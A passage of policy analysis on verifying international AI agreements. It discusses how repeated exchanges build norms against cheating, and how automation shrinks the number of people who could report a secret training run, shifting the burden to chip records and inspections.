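Repetition may matter more than time in forming a norm. A monthly exchange would give officials 36 rounds of practice in three years, whereas the Group of Scientific Experts ran three large trials of test-ban monitoring in two decades. Even a partial norm would be useful, since a mild dislike of cheating lowers the detection rate that monitors need. Governments can change their language within two years, as they did between the two Paris meetings. But they may drop the new language just as quickly, and no one has yet had to make a large sacrifice to keep these promises.

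The harder problem is that norms depend on people, and Burnham's office warns that developing AI might soon involve few humans or none. If a secret run that once took 50 people takes five, and each still has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone does so falls from 64 percent to about 10. This is about the same as if the norm had weakened until each of the original 50 had only a 0.2 percent chance of reporting the run. Monitors would have to make up the difference with chip records and inspections.
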